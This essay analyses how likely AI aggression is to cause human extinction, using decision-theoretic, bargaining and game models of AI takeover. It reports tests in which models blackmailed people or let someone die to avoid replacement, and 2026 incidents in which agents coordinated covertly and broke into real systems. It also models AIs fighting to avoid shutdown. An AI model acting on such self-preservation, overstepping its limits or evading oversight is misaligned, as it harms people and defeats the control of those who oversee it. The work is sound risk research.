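# AI Aggression and Human Extinction: How Likely It Is and Why It Would Be Very Bad

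## The claim and the questions it breaks into

The risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause the death of every human. As early as 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world, and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) calls the three most cited AI researchers in history. Specialists still disagree widely about the size of the risk, and in September 2026 current and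 former employees of the leading AI companies argued about it in public.

One worry about AI is that AI systems will attack humanity, win, and kill everyone. People who take this worry seriously nearly always add that this would be very bad. That judgment may seem obvious, but it is a different kind of claim from the rest and needs a different kind of support.

### The argument in five premises

Set out step by step, the case runs as follows.

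1. People build AI agents capable enough to threaten humanity.
2. One or more of these agents attacks humanity.
3. The attack succeeds.
4. As a result of that success, every human dies.
5. The death of every human is very bad by human standards.

Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims, so evidence about machines, computer security, weapons and human survival bears on them. Premise 5 is a value judgement, which no experiment on an AI system could confirm or refute. Someone could therefore think the first four premises are close to certain and be untroubled by the prospect of extinction, or think extinction would be the worst thing that could ever happen but give it a one in a million chance.

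Premise 1 needs a definition of "capable." Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires all three of these properties: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives; and its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. This falls well short of omniscience. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, point out that numbers might substitute for superior intelligence if millions of AIs at roughly human level ran large parts of the economy and the weapons systems.

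Other authors divide the argument differently. Cappelen and his co-authors use two premises: AI becomes extremely powerful, and if it does, it destroys humanity. Dung uses four in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, and Carlsmith uses six. Carlsmith's first two, on whether such systems are feasible and whether anyone has strong incentives to build them, correspond to premise 1 above. The next two cover how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways, and whether some deployed systems will seek it and cause over a trillion dollars in damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity, and the sixth is that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. None of the six requires anyone to die, so an argument for extinction needs a further step, which is premise 4 above.

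### What counts as an attack

AI aggression is an attempt by one or more AI systems to seize power over humanity or destroy it, against humanity's will. Takeover is aggression that succeeds, leaving AI systems with effectively all power and humans unable to take it back.

An attack is "deliberate" in this sense when an AI system selects its actions because they lead to power over people or to their destruction. The system doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a system that ranks courses of action by how well each serves some objective. If staying switched on makes success more likely than accepting a shutdown, then staying on ranks higher, and so may whatever keeps people away from the switch. Gaining money, computing power or freedom of action can rank higher for the same reason. Carlsmith extends this reasoning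 to killing, since harming humans might be useful to an AI if they threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources.

An incentive in an idealised model does not establish that a trained system would act on it, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress. They also list ways the ranking could reverse: the task may be finished, another system may be able to take over, or the objective may favour accepting interruption.

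In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein treats war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal. He allows the AI side to be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a coalition of different systems under some agreement. Aggression is slightly broader than war in this sense, since an AI could go a long way towards seizing power peacefully, for example by selling services that people come to depend on.

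Much bad behaviour by AI systems falls short of aggression. When OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, they attacked a company but did not try to rule or destroy humanity. A conflict of goals is not aggression either, just as two countries can want the same province without being at war. A transfer of power that people freely choose also does not count. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, but objects to having it forced on humanity by systems it has lost control of.

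### Endpoints that are easy to confuse

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that public debate tends to run together.

- **Human extinction**: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse**: humans may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent human disempowerment**: humans permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may be numerous and prosperous.

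Existential catastrophe is the name for the whole family: extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Extinction is by far the hardest of the three to cause. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. People live on every continent, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. A process that brought down governments, power grids and global trade would still need another way to kill people in mountain villages, on remote islands, in Antarctic stations and in submarines. Civilisation could therefore collapse without humans going extinct, and evidence that AI could cause collapse is weak evidence that it would cause extinction.

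Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating a probability as an outcome. A group of survivors with poor odds is not extinct, and neither is a population that can no longer reproduce. Concluding that either will go extinct requires further assumptions about biology and about what technology the survivors still have.

There is also a difference in kind between the terms. Whether anyone is alive is a matter of fact. Whether something is an existential catastrophe is partly a matter of value, because the definition refers to what humanity's prospects were worth. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines the term as an event that drastically reduces the value of the courses civilisation could realistically take. A person who expected AI systems to create a splendid future on their own could accept that humans will lose all power and deny that this would be a catastrophe. (Carlsmith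 does not share the optimism, at least where it rests on the idea that intelligent systems will converge on what is right.)

Writers on AI risk use their terms loosely, so two people who each put the risk at "ten per cent" may be talking about quite different events. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of human autonomy as humanity failing to survive, but they exclude political control by AI alone. They note that doom is less probable when it is defined more strictly. The usual phrase in policy documents is "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses it for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It adds that even when regaining control is impossible, the result will not always be extinction.

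### Chaining the probabilities

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose a traveller takes a train to a port and then a ferry, and the train is late on one trip in five. When the train is late, the traveller misses the ferry half the time. When both happen, the traveller has to spend the night at the port three times in ten. The probability of a night at the port because of a late train is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

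The middle number has to be the chance of missing the ferry *given a late train*. The traveller might miss the ferry on only 12 per cent of all trips, including those when the train is on time. Using 0.12 instead of 0.5 gives 0.7 per cent, about a quarter of the right answer.

The factual part of the argument has the same shape. Let A be the event that an AI attacks humanity, S that an attack succeeds, and E that all humans die as a result. Then

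P(extinction through aggression) = P(A) × P(S|A) × P(E|S)

where P(S|A) reads "the probability of S given A". The last term can leave A out because no attack succeeds unless somebody makes one. Since several systems might attack at different times, it is cleanest to read A as at least one attack in the period and S as at least one success. The rule does not require the events to be independent of each other, a point Sienicki and Sienicki make about a similar calculation. The dependence is already inside the conditional terms.

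Those terms are easy to get wrong in the way the ferry example shows. P(S|A) is the chance of success in a world where some AI *has* tried to defeat humanity, not the chance that a typical advanced AI could do so if it tried. In that world, safeguards have already failed at least once, and, as Carlsmith observes, a strategically competent attacker is less likely to make bids for power that are likely to fail. Carlsmith also worries that people find it hard to imagine really updating on the earlier steps, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. The number of steps also matters, because people are often reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the product. But packing everything into one or two premises can hide how many things have to happen.

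All three terms depend on two conditions that the notation leaves out. The first is premise 1, that people do build such AI, so a forecast for the actual world must also be multiplied by the probability that they do. The second is a stated time span. Carlsmith's argument runs to 2070 and Dung's to 2100, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. Multiplying one author's chance of an attack by 2070 with another's chance of extinction over millennia gives a meaningless number. If an AI took over in 2060 and the last human died in 2300, E would be true on the long span and false on the short ones.

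The product of the first two terms, P(A) × P(S|A), is the probability of takeover. The probability of a takeover that leaves people alive is P(A) × P(S|A) × (1 − P(E|S)). The extinction figure excludes these outcomes, although most writers would count them as existential catastrophes.

### Routes that need no attack

AI could also end humanity without being aggressive. Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios in which all or almost all humans are killed by whether a state, an institution, an individual, an AI, or no one intended the killing. In their example without such intent, robots win legal rights and become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops, and most people starve. In their example about states, governments program red lines into automated drone fleets, and one border violation sets off another until the war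 is global.

Human misuse differs most clearly from AI aggression, since the AI may do exactly what its user asks and the malice is entirely human. In an accident, the harm is unintended and may come from a system that is unreliable in conditions its designers never tested. People could also lose influence gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which people hand over economic, cultural and political functions to AI bit by bit, with no overtly hostile system involved, until human preferences have little influence on society.

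These categories overlap in places. An AI might seize the world's industry to pursue some project, with no interest in humans either way, and wreck the food supply as a by-product. Critch and Tsimerman would class the deaths as unintentional because nobody meant to kill, but the case is still aggression by the definition used above, because the AI seized power deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for both accidental and intentional cases, and for cases where people release a highly autonomous system on purpose.

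The total probability of extinction from AI is the probability of extinction through AI aggression plus the probability that AI causes extinction without a successful attack. A low estimate for aggression therefore doesn't establish that AI risk as a whole is low.

### Three readings of "by human standards"

Premise 5 depends on a phrase that people use without explaining. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* uses a similar phrase in a premise that a future outside human control is likely to be "bad according to human values". The phrase in Premise 5 could mean at least three things.

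"Very bad" could mean *bad for human interests*. On this reading, the question is how people fare, which their opinions do not settle. For example, someone who dies at thirty may lose decades of good life whether or not they ever thought about the matter. This reading leaves open whose interests count, and in particular whether people who would have been born later have interests at all.

"Very bad" could mean bad by the values most people hold. Part of the question is then empirical, because researchers can ask people what they care about and how much. People's values may not match their interests, since people also care about languages, works of art, other species and the continuation of projects they will never see finished. They might also care less about the distant future than some philosophers think they should.

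Or it could mean *bad by the moral theories that humans defend*. These theories disagree about extinction, and the philosopher Émile Torres has classified the different views. David Benatar, for example, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that it would be better if no more people came into existence. If nearly everyone in a survey called extinction terrible, that would settle whether it is bad by the majority's values, but it would not refute Benatar's argument.

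## Estimating whether an AI would attack

P(A) is the probability of at least one attack. Because no such attack has happened, an estimate has to come from what an AI could gain by attacking, how humans would treat it, and how existing systems behave when a task conflicts with other people's interests.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

Most arguments for a high P(A) begin with instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as getting money or staying switched on, are useful for a very wide range of final aims. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the idea prominent in papers from 2008 and 2012. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such aims because they raise the chance of achieving many goals in many situations.

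*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a mathematical version of the argument, in which power means the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. An agent at a fork in the road can go left, toward a few possible futures, or right, toward copies of all of those plus some others. If we assign rewards to the futures at random, the best future will more often be on the right, because there are more futures there. Shutdown is like a road that leads to only one future, so under most assignments of rewards, the best plan avoids it.

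### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's definition combines two claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, and that agents will therefore pursue it. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Agents that want some power may not want that much, just as many people want a pay rise but very few want to rule the world.

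Misalignment alone does not show that an AI would attack, because some misalignment is harmless. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A dangerous AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or have some other goal that could outweigh it.

Thorstad doubts that training will go that badly wrong. Many of the well-known failures involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests with them. Language models are much better at understanding what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. The model passed this test of moral understanding, but that is fairly weak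 evidence about P(A), because an AI can give the right answer in conversation and still behave badly during a task.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power-seeking among them, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025). Tarsney disagrees. He considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, and treats one position as more powerful than another if it gives the agent a wider range of outcomes to choose from (including gambles between outcomes). On several ways of making this precise, such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But Tarsney sees a serious limitation in that many pairs of positions cannot be ranked by power.

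Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, each with the same ten possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, and the remaining nine are equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, and the other nine share the rest equally. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first position, because it can be sure of avoiding the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of getting that outcome instead of 11 per cent. We can't predict which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

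Near-absolute power is different because an agent that has it can bring about almost any outcome, including the one it likes best. Tarsney therefore expects most agents that maximise expected value to find such power tempting, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world with many strong actors, where none could get close to absolute power, instrumental convergence might predict little about what AIs do.

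In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the convergence argument against two further objections. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power, and that seeking it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. Having fun tonight takes little power, but an AI trying to maximise pleasure, with no limit in time or space, could always use more. They expect strong incentives to push developers towards AIs with such open-ended goals.

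The other objection is that a trained AI may have many competing habits rather than consistently pursue a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a generally capable AI would still need to plan, and a system that plans would recognise that power is useful. They do not reply to Gallow separately, because his paper mostly concerns one-off choices and they expect the dangerous behaviour to involve sequences of choices. They conclude that the argument is credible but that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

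The two sides are closer than they may appear. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stipulate an AI that is able to dominate humanity and could take over easily, at little loss to itself. Tarsney also thinks convergence is most predictive in roughly this case. This doesn't settle Thorstad's question of whether the AI would have other values that make winning unattractive, or whether an AI would attack if it might well lose or if it benefits from cooperating.

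### A rule for attacking or cooperating

A simple decision rule brings these questions together. Let q be the AI's estimate of its chance of success. Let V(win), V(lose) and V(cooperate) be the values it places on winning, on trying and failing, and on not attacking. An AI that maximises expected value attacks if

q × V(win) + (1 − q) × V(lose) > V(cooperate)

If V(win) = 100, V(lose) = 0 and V(cooperate) = 30, the expected value of attacking is 100q, so the AI attacks when q is above 0.3. If people raise the value of cooperating to 60, it attacks only when q is above 0.6. An AI that gives itself a 45 per cent chance of winning would attack in the first case and cooperate in the second, even with the same goals and abilities.

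As long as the AI prefers winning to losing, the threshold is

q* = (V(cooperate) − V(lose)) / (V(win) − V(lose))

If an AI expects humans to delete it whatever it does, V(cooperate) is close to V(lose) and the threshold is close to zero. It then has a reason to try even an attack that will almost certainly fail. But V(win) has to count everything the AI cares about, including any harm it would do by attacking. An AI with Thorstad's attitude to bank robbery might put V(win) at 20 and V(cooperate) at 30, and it would not attack even if it were certain to succeed.

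The rule also affects how to read good behaviour. A weak AI has a low q and will cooperate whether or not it would attack if it were stronger. An AI that expects to become stronger has an additional reason to wait, since part of the value of cooperating now is the chance to attack later. The fact that no AI has yet attacked humanity is therefore only slight evidence about what much more capable systems would do. (An overconfident AI might attack too early. This would still count towards P(A), though it would bring down P(S|A).)

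Since A only requires one attack, the number of systems matters too. If each of 100 AIs had an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63 per cent. But the AIs' decisions would probably not be independent. If all 100 were copies of one model in similar circumstances, that chance could be close to 1 per cent, because whatever kept one copy from attacking would usually stop the others.

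### A model in which the AI fears shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates the value of cooperating for an AI that humans may switch off. While it cooperates, the AI earns one unit of reward at each time step, and humans permanently shut it down with probability p at each step. A reward one step later is worth only γ times as much to the AI, where γ is below 1. The expected total discounted reward from cooperating is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

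If the AI confronts humans, it pays a one-off cost C, forgoes that step's reward, and is then safe from shutdown forever. This is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. Confrontation is therefore the better choice when C is below the threshold

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the threshold is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. A patient AI facing a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove that risk. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9, would give up only about 3.7 steps' worth, even if the risk were 10 per cent per step. At γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5 the threshold is negative, so the AI would not fight even if fighting carried no penalty.

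In Saklakov's formula, C* also depends heavily on how likely humans are to shut the AI down. With γ still at 0.99, cutting the shutdown risk from 1 per cent per step to 0.1 per cent lowers C* from 48.75 to about 8. At zero risk, C* falls to −1, because the AI has no shutdown to avoid and would lose a step's reward by fighting.

The model's main simplification is that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q and that the AI gets nothing further if it fails. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 10, the AI would attack only if q were above about 0.61, whereas in the original model it attacks straight away. Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans by default. That seems too strong to me, because the formula supports it only for an AI that is sure to win at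 a tolerable cost and gets nothing from humans except permission to carry on.

Saklakov also considers what humans would do. If humans know the AI would lose nothing by fighting, they will try to shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible. If the AI would be worse off fighting, both sides can leave each other alone.

### Why two sides might make a deal, and why it might fail

Most conflicts of interest do not end in war, since war destroys things that both sides want. Goldstein analyzes conflict between AIs and humans using the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science that James Fearon set out in 1995. In the model, two sides divide a pot of resources, either by agreement or by fighting.

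Suppose the pot is worth 1, the AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the humans. The AI prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5, and the humans prefer any deal that leaves them more than 0.3, which means giving the AI less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer every split between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. (Goldstein has war destroy a share of the whole pot, which shifts the numbers slightly but leaves room for a deal in the same way.)

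The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Say the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while the humans put the AI's chance at 0.4. The AI will accept no less than 0.7. The humans expect to get 0.5 from a war, so they will offer no more than the remaining 0.5. In this example, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 0.2, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

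Goldstein gives several reasons to expect disagreements like this. Nobody can convert a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of military victory, there are no past wars between AIs and humans to learn from, and AIs may analyse the same information very differently from people. Both sides would have reasons to bluff. Many humans might also refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent, in effect putting their own chance of victory at 100%.

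A deal can also fail because the two sides cannot trust each other to keep it, even if they agree on the odds of winning a war. Goldstein's main worry here is that AIs will keep getting stronger. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot worth 1, and a war in the first round decides who gets both pots. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.9 in the second round, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. If the humans attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, the AI could give them at most the entire first pot now and would leave them no more than 0.2 of the second, because it could get 0.8 by fighting then. Waiting therefore gets the humans at most 1.2, so they attack now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first.

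The AI could avoid this by binding itself to be generous later, but it may be unable to make that promise believable. Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation make the problem worse, such as whether an AI may improve itself or whether humans keep an off-switch. An agreement on either changes the balance of power that the agreement depends on. Goldstein therefore recommends measuring AI capabilities better, to reduce disagreement about the odds, and limiting how fast those capabilities grow.

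### Would legal rights make an attack less likely?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. AI systems are property, and a company that owns a misaligned AI has good commercial reasons to shut it down or retrain it. The AI has reasons to resist, and because the police and the courts would back the company, it also has reasons to see humans in general as a threat. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell, and a human "attack" includes shutdown, retraining and total control.

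| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same reasoning applies to the humans. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first is better than defending, and they acknowledge that the situation could also fit other games in which attacking is not always best.

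Salib and Goldstein think that giving the AI a right not to be switched off or deleted would be a fragile remedy. It works in one version of their model, where the AI gets 1,500 by obeying humans who exploit its labour and 1,000 by fighting them. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting it. If they stopped exploiting it, the AI would do better by attacking. Each concession would also leave humans worse off, so the AI would expect them to go back on it.

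They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary, smaller contracts. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and both sides would gain. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack. Trade therefore raises V(cooperate) in the decision rule.

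This result depends on how much the AI cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. With their numbers, though, it could mean that no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth 99 per cent as much to the AI as the one before, an endless series of them has a total value of only 300. For trade to beat a surprise attack, each exchange would have to be worth more than 99.94 per cent as much as the one before. Their payoffs are only illustrative, and larger gains from trade would lower this threshold. Trade restrains patient AIs best, but in Saklakov's model patient AIs are also the most willing to fight to avoid shutdown. Patience could therefore lower P(A) if humans offer an AI a long future of trade, or raise it if they keep the AI at constant risk of deletion.

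In Salib and Goldstein's model, mutual attack remains stable even when both sides would gain most from trade, because neither wants to be the only one not attacking. Each has to trust that the other will cooperate, and Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the opportunity to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence applies only loosely to AIs, because it comes from groups of people with similar abilities and needs.

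Matthew Barnett makes a related argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. His example is an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. If it can own property, it can buy paperclips or build a factory. Theft or violence would risk imprisonment or deactivation, which would stop it from making paperclips. Barnett thinks most misaligned AIs would have the same reason to obey the law, apart from the few whose goals directly involve breaking it.

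A commenter on the essay replies that an AI will look for ways around any law that keeps it from something it wants. If it may own property but may not do something profitable and destructive, it will consider doing that thing in secret and weigh the chance of getting caught. The commenter argues that human societies are peaceful partly because nearly everyone strongly wants to fit in, a desire that powerful AIs may lack. Barnett answers that differences in values alone don't produce conflict, and that institutions can make cooperation the better strategy for most agents. Both could be right about different AIs, because a law that raises the value of cooperating will deter an AI that expects to get caught but may do little to deter one that doesn't.

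The most serious worry about the proposal is that rights would strengthen a misaligned AI, which could use its earnings to buy computing power, influence or weapons. In the decision rule, rights might raise V(cooperate) from 30 to 60, and so raise the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, while the AI's new wealth raised its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.7. Its chance of winning would then exceed the threshold, so rights would lead it to attack when it otherwise would not have.

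Salib and Goldstein argue that rights make little difference to AIs that humans can easily control, or to AIs so powerful that they could win with almost no losses. For the AIs in between, rights increase the danger only if the AI can use them to become so strong that it no longer fears war or gains from trade. They expect this to take a great deal of power, because an AI better than humans at everything may still gain by leaving less valuable work to them. In an earlier article, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), they also argue that rights would give AIs something to lose, so the law could deter them from buying weapons or upgrading themselves.

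Salib and Goldstein's reply relies heavily on the prisoner's dilemma. In that model, moderately powerful AIs almost always attack unless they have rights, so the worst that rights can do is delay a war and make it harder for humans to win. If such AIs would probably not have attacked anyway, rights would remove much less risk, and the danger of strengthening the AIs matters more. Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade might stop protecting people if AIs came to need a scarce resource that humans need to survive, such as energy.

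Whichever side is right about rights, P(A) depends partly on how often humans shut AIs down, what they offer them and whether their promises are believable. A forecaster therefore also has to forecast human policy, and a change in policy could alter the estimate more than any refinement of the theory. Suppose there is an even chance that humans adopt arrangements under which P(A) is 5 per cent, and that otherwise it is 25 per cent. The overall estimate is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15, or 15 per cent.

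### What AI systems have done so far

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 language models from several companies in an experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to the company's email. In some versions the model learned that the company was going to replace it, and in others the company's plans conflicted with the goal the model had been given. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail or leaking secrets. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of trials in one scenario.

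In the most extreme scenario, the executive who planned the replacement was in mortal danger, and the model could stop help from reaching him. Most of the models did so in at least some trials. This is relevant to Thorstad's cancer example because these systems could explain why killing is wrong, yet some of them chose an action that would have led to a death when it served their goal. But Anthropic had deliberately built the scenarios to leave few good options, called the lethal one extremely contrived, and had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55 per cent of the time when it stated that it believed the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it stated that it was in a test. It is hard to know how far a model's stated reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour, a doubt that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise about similar experiments from 2024.

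The incidents of 2026 involved real victims. METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's best guess is that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

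Anthropic examined four break-ins by its own Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had played down signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but the assessment did not cover a separate incident that UK government testers had reported.

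These incidents are fairly strong evidence of recklessness. The systems caused harm, or risked causing it, to complete a narrow task, and in the Hugging Face case large numbers of them worked together despite measures meant to separate them. An AI that dismisses signs that its targets are real could do great damage without deciding to harm anyone. But nothing in either assessment suggests that the systems were trying to gain power over humanity. The agents were trying to find out how a test was scored, a small goal that did not require lasting control over anyone. In Thorstad's terms, the incidents show AIs pursuing useful means too far, but not whether any would go as far as disempowering humanity.

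### Updating on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to turn this evidence into a number. Let D be the hypothesis that the most capable AIs of the coming years will be disposed to attack humanity if they see a good enough chance of winning. Suppose someone starts out with a probability of 10 per cent for D. They think that incidents like those of 2026 had a 60 per cent chance of happening if D is true, and a 30 per cent chance if it is false, since ordinary carelessness in training could also produce them. Their new probability for D is

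(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18 per cent

The inputs are made up, and the answer is sensitive to them. Someone who thinks careless training would have produced such incidents half the time, even if D is false, would get an answer of about 12 per cent. The ratio between the two likelihoods matters most, and people who agree on every detail of the incidents can reasonably disagree about it.

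The first of Anthropic's four incidents should move the estimate much more than the others. The models had similar training, and the same kind of configuration error exposed them, so the other incidents were much less surprising after the first. Doubling the odds four times, which would take the same person from 10 per cent to 64 per cent, wrongly treats the incidents as independent.

D also differs from A because a disposition to attack leads to an attack only if some AI comes to believe that its chances of success exceed its threshold. If P(D) is 18 per cent and the probability of that happening within the period, given D, is 50 per cent, then D contributes about 9 percentage points to P(A). Better security would lower the 50 per cent figure, as would better terms for AIs that cooperate, provided the terms did not also make the AIs much stronger. An estimate of P(A) should then add the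 probability of attacks by AIs without this general disposition, such as one that ends up seizing power while recklessly pursuing an ordinary task.

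## Estimating whether an attack could succeed

P(S|A) is the probability that at least one attack succeeds, given that some AI attacks. An attack succeeds if the AI gains lasting control over living people or kills everyone without first controlling them. Killing everyone counts as success even if the AI breaks down soon afterwards, because nobody is left to take back power.

These outcomes require very different things of an attacker, so it is best to estimate them separately. Suppose an attack has an 8 per cent chance of ending in lasting control and another 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone directly. P(S|A) is then 8.5 per cent. About 6 per cent of the successes are direct exterminations, so P(E|S) is at least that high, even if an AI that gained control would treat people well. A failed attack could still kill a great many people, but P(S|A) does not include those deaths.

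### The RAND study of direct extermination

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they based this on humans being too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

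The team did not estimate a probability, because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They took three threats that people commonly regard as existential, worked out how an AI might exploit each, and looked for anything that would leave survivors, since they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

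**Nuclear weapons.** The team considered an AI that governments had included in launch decisions, an AI that deceived the people making those decisions, and an AI that took control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

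The team could not decide whether an attack with pathogens was likely to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases could kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so the AI would need another way to reach them.

**Geoengineering.** According to the team, ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis. The report adds that AI's role in causing it is unclear.

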